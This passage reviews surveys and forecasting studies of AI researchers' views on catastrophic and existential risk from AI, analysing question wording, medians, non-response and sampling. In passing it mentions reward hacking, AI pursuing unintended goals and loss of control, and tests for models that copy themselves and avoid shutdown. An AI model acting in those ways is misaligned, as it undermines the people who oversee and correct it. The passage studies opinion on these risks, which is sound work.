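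The result is harder to interpret because respondents were comparing with current priority. If society already gave safety research more attention in 2022 than in 2016, people who wanted still more were making a stronger demand. The survey question also used a broad definition of safety research, as work mainly intended to minimise the risks of AI systems, which can include the risk of a biased hiring tool. In 2023 half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias, and it made no difference to the answers. The rise therefore shows more support for reducing AI risks in general, and it could come from concern about harm from deployed systems as well as mass harm.

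Respondents also answered a more specific question about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system could carry out a request to the letter and still produce a result that nobody intended. This is the proxy problem that connects some fairness failures with reward hacking. Respondents rated it as more important and more difficult in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. In 2023, 54% called it "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field". Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, which suggests that many researchers consider it serious but not urgent.

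Optimism also declined. The median chance of an extremely good effect was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both later waves. Zhang and colleagues also found a median of 20% in 2019, so most of the decline may have happened between 2019 and 2022. The median chance of an extremely bad effect did not change. In 2023, 68% of respondents still thought good effects more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists (48%) gave an extremely bad effect at least a 5% chance, so many researchers were both hopeful and concerned.

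Views on recursive self-improvement changed little. One question presented the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Another question asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than people in all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 10% in all three waves. For 30 years after, the median rose from 50% in 2016 to 60%.

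In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", down from 59% in 2022. The question does not specify whose concerns it means, and a researcher can believe both that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and that most public discussion of it is confused. Even so, the answers are a reason not to assume that everyone who gave 5% supports the researchers who campaign on the issue.

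### The forecast date came closer

Between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. The year for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

The researchers calculated these years from respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

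The estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of such AI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the first group put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away.

The gap was even larger when the team asked about occupations. The forecast for when machines could do every human *task* better and more cheaply was 2047, while the forecast for every human *job* was 2116. The two events are nearly identical, since jobs consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference, but a gap of more than 60 years appears in all three waves.

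The year 2047 is therefore a poor guide to when such AI will arrive. The shift between waves is better evidence, because wording effects present in both waves largely cancel out. The shift was statistically significant among people given set probabilities. People given set periods in 2023 produced the longer forecast, 34 years, but even that was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The forecast for all jobs also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

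Predictions about particular abilities moved less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Compared with the 2016 survey, however, the predicted dates had moved later for 15 of its 18 tasks. Researchers who had overestimated progress on individual tasks in 2016 had apparently corrected themselves by 2022.

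Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, but their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad effect fell. The surveys therefore don't support treating shorter timelines as a sign of greater concern, as people sometimes do because an earlier arrival leaves less time to make AI safe.

### Why the same wave gave medians of 5% and 10%

Besides the question on long-run effects, respondents received one of three questions on the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions differ in the cause and timing of this outcome. The table gives the 2023 results.

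| Version | Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances", at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Century | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These results look inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the control version cannot be more probable than the one in the general version. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should give compatible answers.

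Most of the apparent conflict comes from using the median. Slightly more than half of the people who saw the control version answered 10% or more, compared with slightly fewer than half of those who saw the general version. The difference was four percentage points, but it doubled the median because few people choose a number between 5% and 10%. It could also be due to chance, since the sampling error is nearly five points either way.

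However, the control version also had the higher median in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version, so there may be a small real effect. One possible reason is that naming a specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. Another is that the wording is ambiguous, and some respondents may have estimated how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control AI, leaving out the chance that they can. The century version drew fewer high answers than the general version, as it should, because it excludes anything that happens later.

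It would therefore be a mistake to quote 10% as researchers' estimate for loss of control and 5% as their estimate for AI as a whole. The answers also don't show how much of the risk people attribute to loss of control and how much to misuse, which the general version of the question includes.

The mean is much higher than the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version. From the same survey, a journalist could accurately report that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, 10% or 16%.

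### Language-technology researchers in 2022

Like the AI Impacts surveys, a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues found concern about mass harm before ChatGPT appeared. They surveyed researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers process human language. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

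This result is evidence that the worry had spread beyond safety specialists by then, but it is hard to compare with the AI Impacts figures. People with very different probability estimates could all call an outcome "plausible". The statement also includes harms less severe than extinction or permanent disempowerment, since a nuclear war would be a mass harm from which humanity might recover. But it mentions only decisions made by AI, so it seems to leave out misuse, where people make the decisions. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, or about 5%, so selection bias is a greater risk than in the AI Impacts surveys. Because the result covers a single year, it cannot show whether concern among language researchers was rising.

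### Criticism of the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom Grace's team invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported his objection that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. He argued that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

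Grace replies that much of the survey concerns other subjects. Half of the respondents rated eleven scenarios, including everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. AI Impacts adds that four different questions about extinction or a similar outcome had median answers of 5% or 10%, so the result does not depend on the wording of one question.

This answers the criticism that the survey is only about doom. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich's main point, because all four questions mention human extinction. If mentioning extinction makes respondents take it more seriously, it would raise the answers to all four questions, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. A better test would be to ask some respondents to list the possible long-run effects of AI themselves and estimate the chance of each. Dietterich's objection is weaker against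 comparisons over time, because respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 all read nearly the same wording.

The outcomes in the questions are also vague, and Grace largely agrees with the critics on this point. The phrase "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" gives one example but doesn't define how bad an outcome must be to count. In the other questions, the team deliberately combined extinction with disempowerment to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity's prospects. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability people assign is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. In written comments, some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction.

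Given that concession, it is accurate to report that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, but not that they see a 5% chance of human extinction. The vagueness also limits what the series can show about change. If respondents in 2016 mostly imagined robots killing everyone, and respondents in 2023 mostly imagined a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, their medians could match even though their concerns had changed.

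A more technical objection is that people are bad at expressing very small probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might type 5% because it feels like a small number. Some evidence supports this. A team led by Ezra Karger gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates for extinction were nearly a million times lower than estimates given as percentages.

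AI Impacts replies that a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. It adds that many respondents gave 10% or much more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of saying "almost never", and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to doubt that the typical 5% means one in a million, though they don't show that it means exactly one in twenty. If the format of the question can change answers so much, 5% is best read as "unlikely, but too likely to ignore".

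Some critics doubt that AI researchers have any basis for such forecasts. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and the wide gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs confirms this. Grace defends the survey on the grounds that the public had often heard that nobody who works on AI is worried, and even rough guesses can refute that. She is right, but this justifies using the survey only as a record of opinion, not treating the 5% as a measurement of the danger.

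### Criticism of who answers

The most serious doubt is about non-response, since 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part. Those who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. However, the audience also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later.

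One of Grace's several replies is that hardly anyone left after seeing the questions about extinction, since 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Few unworried researchers could therefore have abandoned it in disgust that year, but the figure doesn't account for people who never started.

Safety specialists were also too few to have produced the median estimate. Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and this group should include nearly all safety specialists. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad effect at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone in the 10.3% did so and were removed, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given 5% or more, and the median would not change. AI Impacts also reports that people who had thought about the subject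 "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as everyone else.

Researchers who did not respond to the surveys may have different views from those who did. AI Impacts found that women were about a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their absence would bias the result downwards. AI Impacts could only compare characteristics it was able to look up, which did not include opinions about AI risk.

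Some people certainly decline to take the surveys because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. In 2024 Grace's team provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 did so, out of tens of thousands, and two of them feared that such research would have bad consequences, such as drawing attention away from present problems to long-term risks. Grace thinks such refusals are too rare to have much effect, but 12 voluntary explanations are not enough to show whether that is true.

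Nonrespondents would not have to differ much from respondents to change the median. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad effect less than a 5% chance. If just over 51% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. AI Impacts argues that "massive bias" is unlikely, which may be true, but a gap of nine or ten points is not massive.

Concern about mass harm clearly extended beyond a small group of researchers in 2023, even if the typical researcher was somewhat less worried than the typical respondent. About 1,570 published researchers gave an extremely bad effect from AI a chance of at least 5%, and that count does not depend on the views of researchers who did not respond.

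Bias in the surveys distorts the trend in concern mainly when it changes from wave to wave. The response rate fell from 21% to 15% over the series, and the team experimented with payments and made small changes to how it contacted people. These changes could account for movements of a few points. They don't easily explain the 19-point rise in support for safety research, because the venues were the same in 2016 and 2022 and the response rate fell by only four points.

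### Opinion since October 2023

Grace's team ran another wave in 2024, but its results do not appear to have been published. In July 2025 Grace wrote that they "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's request for newer evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In June 2026 the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon". The 2023 wave remains the standard reference. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared 241 language models' answers to the general version of the extinction question with human answers from October 2023.

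Researchers' opinions may have changed in the three years since the 2023 survey, as they have changed quickly before. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following 14 months. The 2023 respondents had not seen AI systems write most of a leading company's code, as Anthropic reported in 2026, or the recent experiments on reward hacking. The outcomes of some of their predictions are now known.

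The surveys do not show whether such rapid progress has made researchers more or less worried, or by how much. Researchers' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the last time they saw a burst of progress. The effect could be different now that AI systems act on their own for long periods, but finding out would require asking researchers the same questions again.

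The population surveyed may also have changed. Each survey samples people who have recently published at the chosen venues, rather than following the same individuals. The results could therefore shift even if no individual's views changed, for example if many newcomers have joined since 2023 or researchers have moved to companies that publish less. The surveys also reach frontier company staff only if they publish at these venues.

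AI researchers' support for slowing AI development may have grown. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In October 2023, Grace's team had asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. "Somewhat slower" or "much slower" was chosen by 35%, while 39% wanted faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. The two results are consistent with rising concern, but the 2023 question was about optimism and did not offer stopping as an option, so part of the difference could come from the wording.

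## Surveys that ask what researchers worry about most

Some surveys compare worry about a catastrophe with worry about other problems, such as disinformation or unemployment. They ask people to name their biggest worry, rate a list of scenarios, or judge how severe each risk is. The probabilities in the AI Impacts surveys do not show how researchers' worries compare in this way.

False information and deliberate misuse were among the leading concerns in all three comparisons below, while bias was not in the top five in any of them. Concern about existential risk depends heavily on the question asked. About 3% of researchers named it when they could give only one worry, but more than 30% expressed serious concern about a closely related scenario when they could rate each one separately.

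### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers around the world an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, from University College London (UCL), believes its survey of more than 4,000 people is the largest of AI researchers so far.

The team found participants through 43,325 papers posted to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers came from four subject categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The team emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random, sent two reminders, and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

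This population is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys, and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, 71% had a PhD, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. They lived in at least 92 countries, but the survey was only in English.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people they had emailed, whereas AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% in 2023. They accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. It is unclear which way this would bias the results, since an interest in AI's effects on society could come from worry about discrimination as easily as from worry about extinction.

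Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team grouped the answers by hand after trying software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three of them. The table shows the eight most common categories and two that concern loss of control.

| Rank | Category | Share of answers |
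|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| 2 | Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| 4 | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| 5 | Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| 6 | General effects on society | 5.2% |
| 7 | Hype | 5.1% |
| 8 | Bias | 4.5% |
| 9 (tied) | Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% |

The answers were widely spread, and no worry reached 11%. More researchers named hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI, than named either bias or existential risk. Bias led existential risk by 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 40 answers, which is only slightly more than sampling error could produce. The survey is therefore poor evidence that researchers care much more about bias than about existential risk.

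Respondents also chose possible harms from a list taken from a survey of the British public. Here they could choose several, and the three they chose most often were disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The same three were the public's most frequent choices.

### How the categories affect the result

The 3.4% figure depends on how the team divided the categories. The team counted the answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but it put disempowerment in a separate category, with 1.0% of answers. One researcher in that category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which would also be an existential risk if it were permanent. Worries about whether people can align and control AI formed another category.

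These three categories add up to 8.4% of answers, which would rank them fourth, just behind misinformation. The true figure is slightly lower because some answers received more than one code. The count is also generous, since someone who worries about alignment may be thinking of a chatbot that ignores instructions rather than a takeover.

A broader definition also raises the figure for fairness, with bias and inequality together accounting for 8.3% of answers, although the inequality category includes worries about who gets rich from AI as well as unequal treatment by AI systems. So bias is a slightly more common answer than existential risk under the narrow definitions, and the two concerns are about equally common under the broad ones.

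The largest category, malicious use, does not show how many respondents had mass harm in mind. It covers use by criminals, armed forces and companies, so it might include both a researcher who fears online scams and one who fears engineered pathogens. The team's example is a respondent who dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI going rogue and worried instead about how people use "way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit".

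O'Donovan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They present the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and argue that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". The phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who contrast it with treating AI as a potential superintelligence. The headline of the team's own account of the survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, includes the answer that the survey "suggests not".

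The evidence does not fully support the headline. Respondents named only their greatest worry, so a researcher who named misinformation might also be very worried about extinction. The result does support the narrower claim that existential risk is far less prominent in researchers' own answers than in public debate about AI.

In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed, which is hard to reconcile with the "normal technology" reading. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but the team did not define it, so some respondents may have had in mind something modest or something a century away. Still, many researchers seem to expect AI to become much more powerful without naming extinction as their main worry.

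### Which researchers gave which answers

Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% compared with 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). This suggests that much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. If so, rapid progress in AI could shift researchers' worries from hype to existential risk without changing their values.

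Women were also more likely than men to name bias as their main worry (8% versus 4%), and 81% of respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure for bias would have been about 6%, putting it in fifth place. The rank of bias in such a survey therefore depends partly on who works in AI research.

Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to worry about hype (7% versus 4%) and jobs (9% versus 7%). They were also more likely to say the public worries too much about AI. But the company researchers in this sample did not necessarily work at frontier companies, since thousands of firms employ someone who has posted a paper on machine learning.

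According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents said that AI had more benefits than risks, 33% that the two were about equal, and 9% that the risks were greater. Researchers who see high benefits may also see high risks. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% saw both, compared with 21% of the public.

The UCL survey covers a single month, so it cannot show whether concern has risen. Tech Brew points out that it also came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Repeating the question would help, but it could still miss a general rise in concern. Each person can name only one main worry, so if researchers became twice as worried about everything, the share naming existential risk might not change.

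### Eleven scenarios, rated one at a time

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents read short descriptions of eleven things that might happen over the next thirty years and rated how much concern each deserved: none, a little, substantial or extreme. They rated each scenario separately, so they could give all eleven the highest rating.

As the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reports, the share who considered a scenario worthy of substantial or extreme concern was highest for these five:

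| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two of the other scenarios closely match the two kinds of concern. In one, biased AI systems make unjust situations worse, for example through racial or gender discrimination in hiring. In the other, developers set a powerful AI system's goals incorrectly and it causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using weapons. Neither reached the top five, but more than 30% of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

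Both scenarios therefore ranked below several in which people use AI against other people. Two of those, engineered viruses and authoritarian rule that relies on AI, could cause mass harm. Much of researchers' concern about mass harm is about misuse, so looking only at the scenario with wrongly set goals would underestimate how many of them are concerned about it.

Like rankings, these ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so two equal ratings can come from very different beliefs.

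In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents reported substantial or extreme concern about misinformation, but only 8.8% of respondents to the UCL survey named it as their main worry. Researchers surely did not lose interest in misinformation between October 2023 and the following summer, so most of the tenfold difference must come from asking people to choose one worry instead of rating each. Existential risk shows a similar gap, between 3.4% in the UCL survey and more than 30% in the AI Impacts survey for the scenario with wrongly set goals. The 3.4% is therefore weak evidence that researchers are unconcerned about existential risk, just as the 8.8% is weak evidence that they are unconcerned about misinformation.

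### How 5% and 3% can both be right

A single group of people could easily produce both the AI Impacts median of 5% and the UCL result, even though the two may look incompatible. For example, 100 researchers might answer as follows.

| Researchers | Chance they give extinction or something comparably bad | What they name as their main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1% | Hype, jobs, misinformation and other problems |
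| 20 | 5% | Malicious use, bias, privacy and other problems |
| 35 | 15% | Malicious use, misinformation, concentration of power and other problems |
| 3 | 70% | Extinction |

The researchers' median estimate is 5%, and the mean is 8.8%. Of the 100 researchers, 58 give at least 5%, and 38 give at least 10%. These figures closely match the 2023 AI Impacts results for an extremely bad long-run effect, but only three researchers name extinction as their main worry.

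The 35 people in the third row give extinction a 15% chance but name something else, perhaps because they think other harms are likelier and closer. For example, someone who is almost certain that AI-generated falsehoods will damage elections within a few years, and thinks that extinction, if it happens, is decades away, would naturally name misinformation. The AI Impacts question was also about AI far beyond today's, whereas the UCL question just asked about "AI", which many people will have understood as the systems they already use.

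If people chose their main worry by multiplying probability by the number of lives at stake, a 5% chance of extinction would outweigh almost every other harm on the UCL list, and anyone who believed that estimate would name extinction. Since so few did, most researchers either choose their worries differently or do not hold such estimates with much conviction. The second possibility fits the evidence that the format of a question can enormously change people's estimates of very small risks.

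We can also infer little about the median from the share naming extinction. If the other 97 researchers in the example had all answered 0%, the median would fall to 0%, but the share naming extinction would still be 3%. Concern can rise without changing either figure. If the 35 researchers who answered 15% changed their answer to 30%, the median would still be 5%, and all 35 might keep the same main worry.

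The example shows that the two results are compatible, but the real results may have a different explanation. Different people answered the two surveys, and the UCL sample included more people from outside the core of AI research, which could account for part of the gap. A future survey could settle this by asking the same researchers for both a probability and their main worry.

### The MIT Delphi study

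*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared risks by severity instead of by how much experts worry about them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. The risks range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

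The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw what the others had written, and could revise their ratings. This method can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding a definition, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But people may drift towards the group's view, so the 272 experts' final ratings are not independent.

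Severity ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The experts spread their probability across these levels for each risk, first assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, without additional safeguards against AI risks. The five most severe risks in this business-as-usual scenario were:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or the ability to copy itself
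- competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to release AI before it is safe
- weapons and cyberattacks
- centralisation of power
- false information

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within the five years, and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance. For 18 of the 24 risks, the chance was at least 10%. In a second scenario with pragmatic safeguards, it stayed above 10% for five risks, including inequality and unemployment as well as environmental harm.

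Neither discrimination nor AI systems pursuing unintended goals, the listed risk most like loss of control, made the top five. However, dangerous capabilities overlap with loss of control, because the definition covers mass harm from misaligned AI as well as from malicious people and system failures. The 21.5% therefore does not show how much of the danger the experts attributed to each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category also overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either.

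These probabilities include events far short of mass harm, so they are less alarming than they look beside the 5% from AI Impacts, even though they cover only five years. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial damage. Hurricane Katrina caused damage on that scale in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people, so it would count as catastrophic only on the financial measure. Civilisation-scale damage to institutions or rights could also qualify. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

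Another reason not to take the percentages literally is that they may imply an implausibly high overall risk. Even in the scenario with safeguards, the panel gave all 24 risks, including discrimination, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The risks overlap, so the panel's implied total could be much lower, but most of the experts probably would not have given a figure near 71% if asked directly.

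Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, was less cautious and called the catastrophic risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds" in its summary. Safety engineers set such thresholds for hazards whose frequency they can estimate from failures and accidents, so the panel's answers are not precise enough for the comparison. The order of the risks is more informative than the percentages, because a loose definition of catastrophe inflates all 24 of them.

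The panel also differed from the samples in the other surveys. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), its members were experts in AI risk from industry, academia, government and the community. That is a sensible choice for ranking risks, but it makes the study weak evidence about AI researchers in general, since people who think a risk is trivial rarely specialise in it. The study also can't show a trend, because its three rounds were part of one exercise and not separate surveys years apart.

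### The November 2026 survey on slowing AI

In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Less is known about this survey than about any of the others. Sandle presented the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

Searches of news sites and the wider web did not find the original report, so it is unclear who paid for the survey, how many researchers answered, how the organisers found them, what they were asked, and what the percentages were. Each of these could change the meaning of the result. For example, a majority would be important news if the respondents were authors at the largest machine-learning conferences, but unsurprising if they were people at a safety conference. The phrase "slowing or stopping" also combines two very different positions,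 so the headline figure would be the same whether 50% wanted a modest slowdown and 3% wanted a halt, or the reverse.

In the UCL survey from summer 2024, four in ten researchers rejected the statement that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% accepted it, Tech Brew reported. The four in ten should include everyone who wanted AI in general to slow down, but could also include people who were happy with the current pace. If the two samples were comparable, a majority in favour of slowing or stopping in 2026 would therefore be a real increase in support for a slowdown.

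That argument has a weakness even if the samples were similar, because the UCL statement was about AI in general and the 2026 result concerns frontier AI. A researcher who wants better medical tools as soon as possible but fears the race to build more capable general models could have agreed with the statement in 2024 and favoured a slowdown in 2026 without changing their mind.

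## Forecasting panels and interviews with specialists

Some studies give participants weeks or months to research a question, write down their reasons and argue with people who disagree, whereas survey respondents usually spend a few minutes on each topic and never have to defend their answers. These arguments have changed few minds, and the answers depend much more on who takes part. In 2022, skilled general forecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. In early 2026, a group of people who lead work on existential risk gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100.

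### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 and presented the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about politics and economics no more than two years ahead.

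Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 within a reasonable time, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what the others would say. The table gives the median forecasts. Those for AI come from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
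|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the last row includes only experts on AI.

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), although they considered AI the more likely cause of extinction. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that part of the disagreement about AI came from some people seeing the world as more dangerous in general.

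The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and worry about existential risk is common in that movement. Experts were also much more likely than superforecasters to drop out (51% against 19%). One reader of the results suggested that experts willing to spend months on such a project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including extinction from AI. However, the AI specialists' median estimate was no higher than the 5% that published researchers gave AI Impacts that summer, and the researchers were estimating a broader outcome with no time limit.

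### Why argument changed so few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts. If participants had weighed each other's evidence, their forecasts should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues think that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, which is easier when a question is so distant that they don't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. That evidence concerns only one side, though, and superforecasters may have dismissed unwelcome arguments just as readily.

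Some participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more practical reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another doubted that written comments suited such complex questions, and had wanted to set up calls.

A smaller study in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to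 AI risk from policymakers and the public, not to anything the sceptics had said.

Ignorance does not explain the remaining gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But by the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about one percentage point on average, from 22.7 to 21.5.

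Much of the disagreement came from assumptions that are hard to test by 2030. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents.

The groups also disagreed about timing. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would do better than people at almost all economically important mental work (medians of 88% for the concerned and 90% for sceptics). But the concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. For the next thousand years, the two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) of severe harm from AI, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery. A sceptic can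 therefore give a tiny figure for 2100 and still take the danger seriously, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Which forecasters have been more accurate

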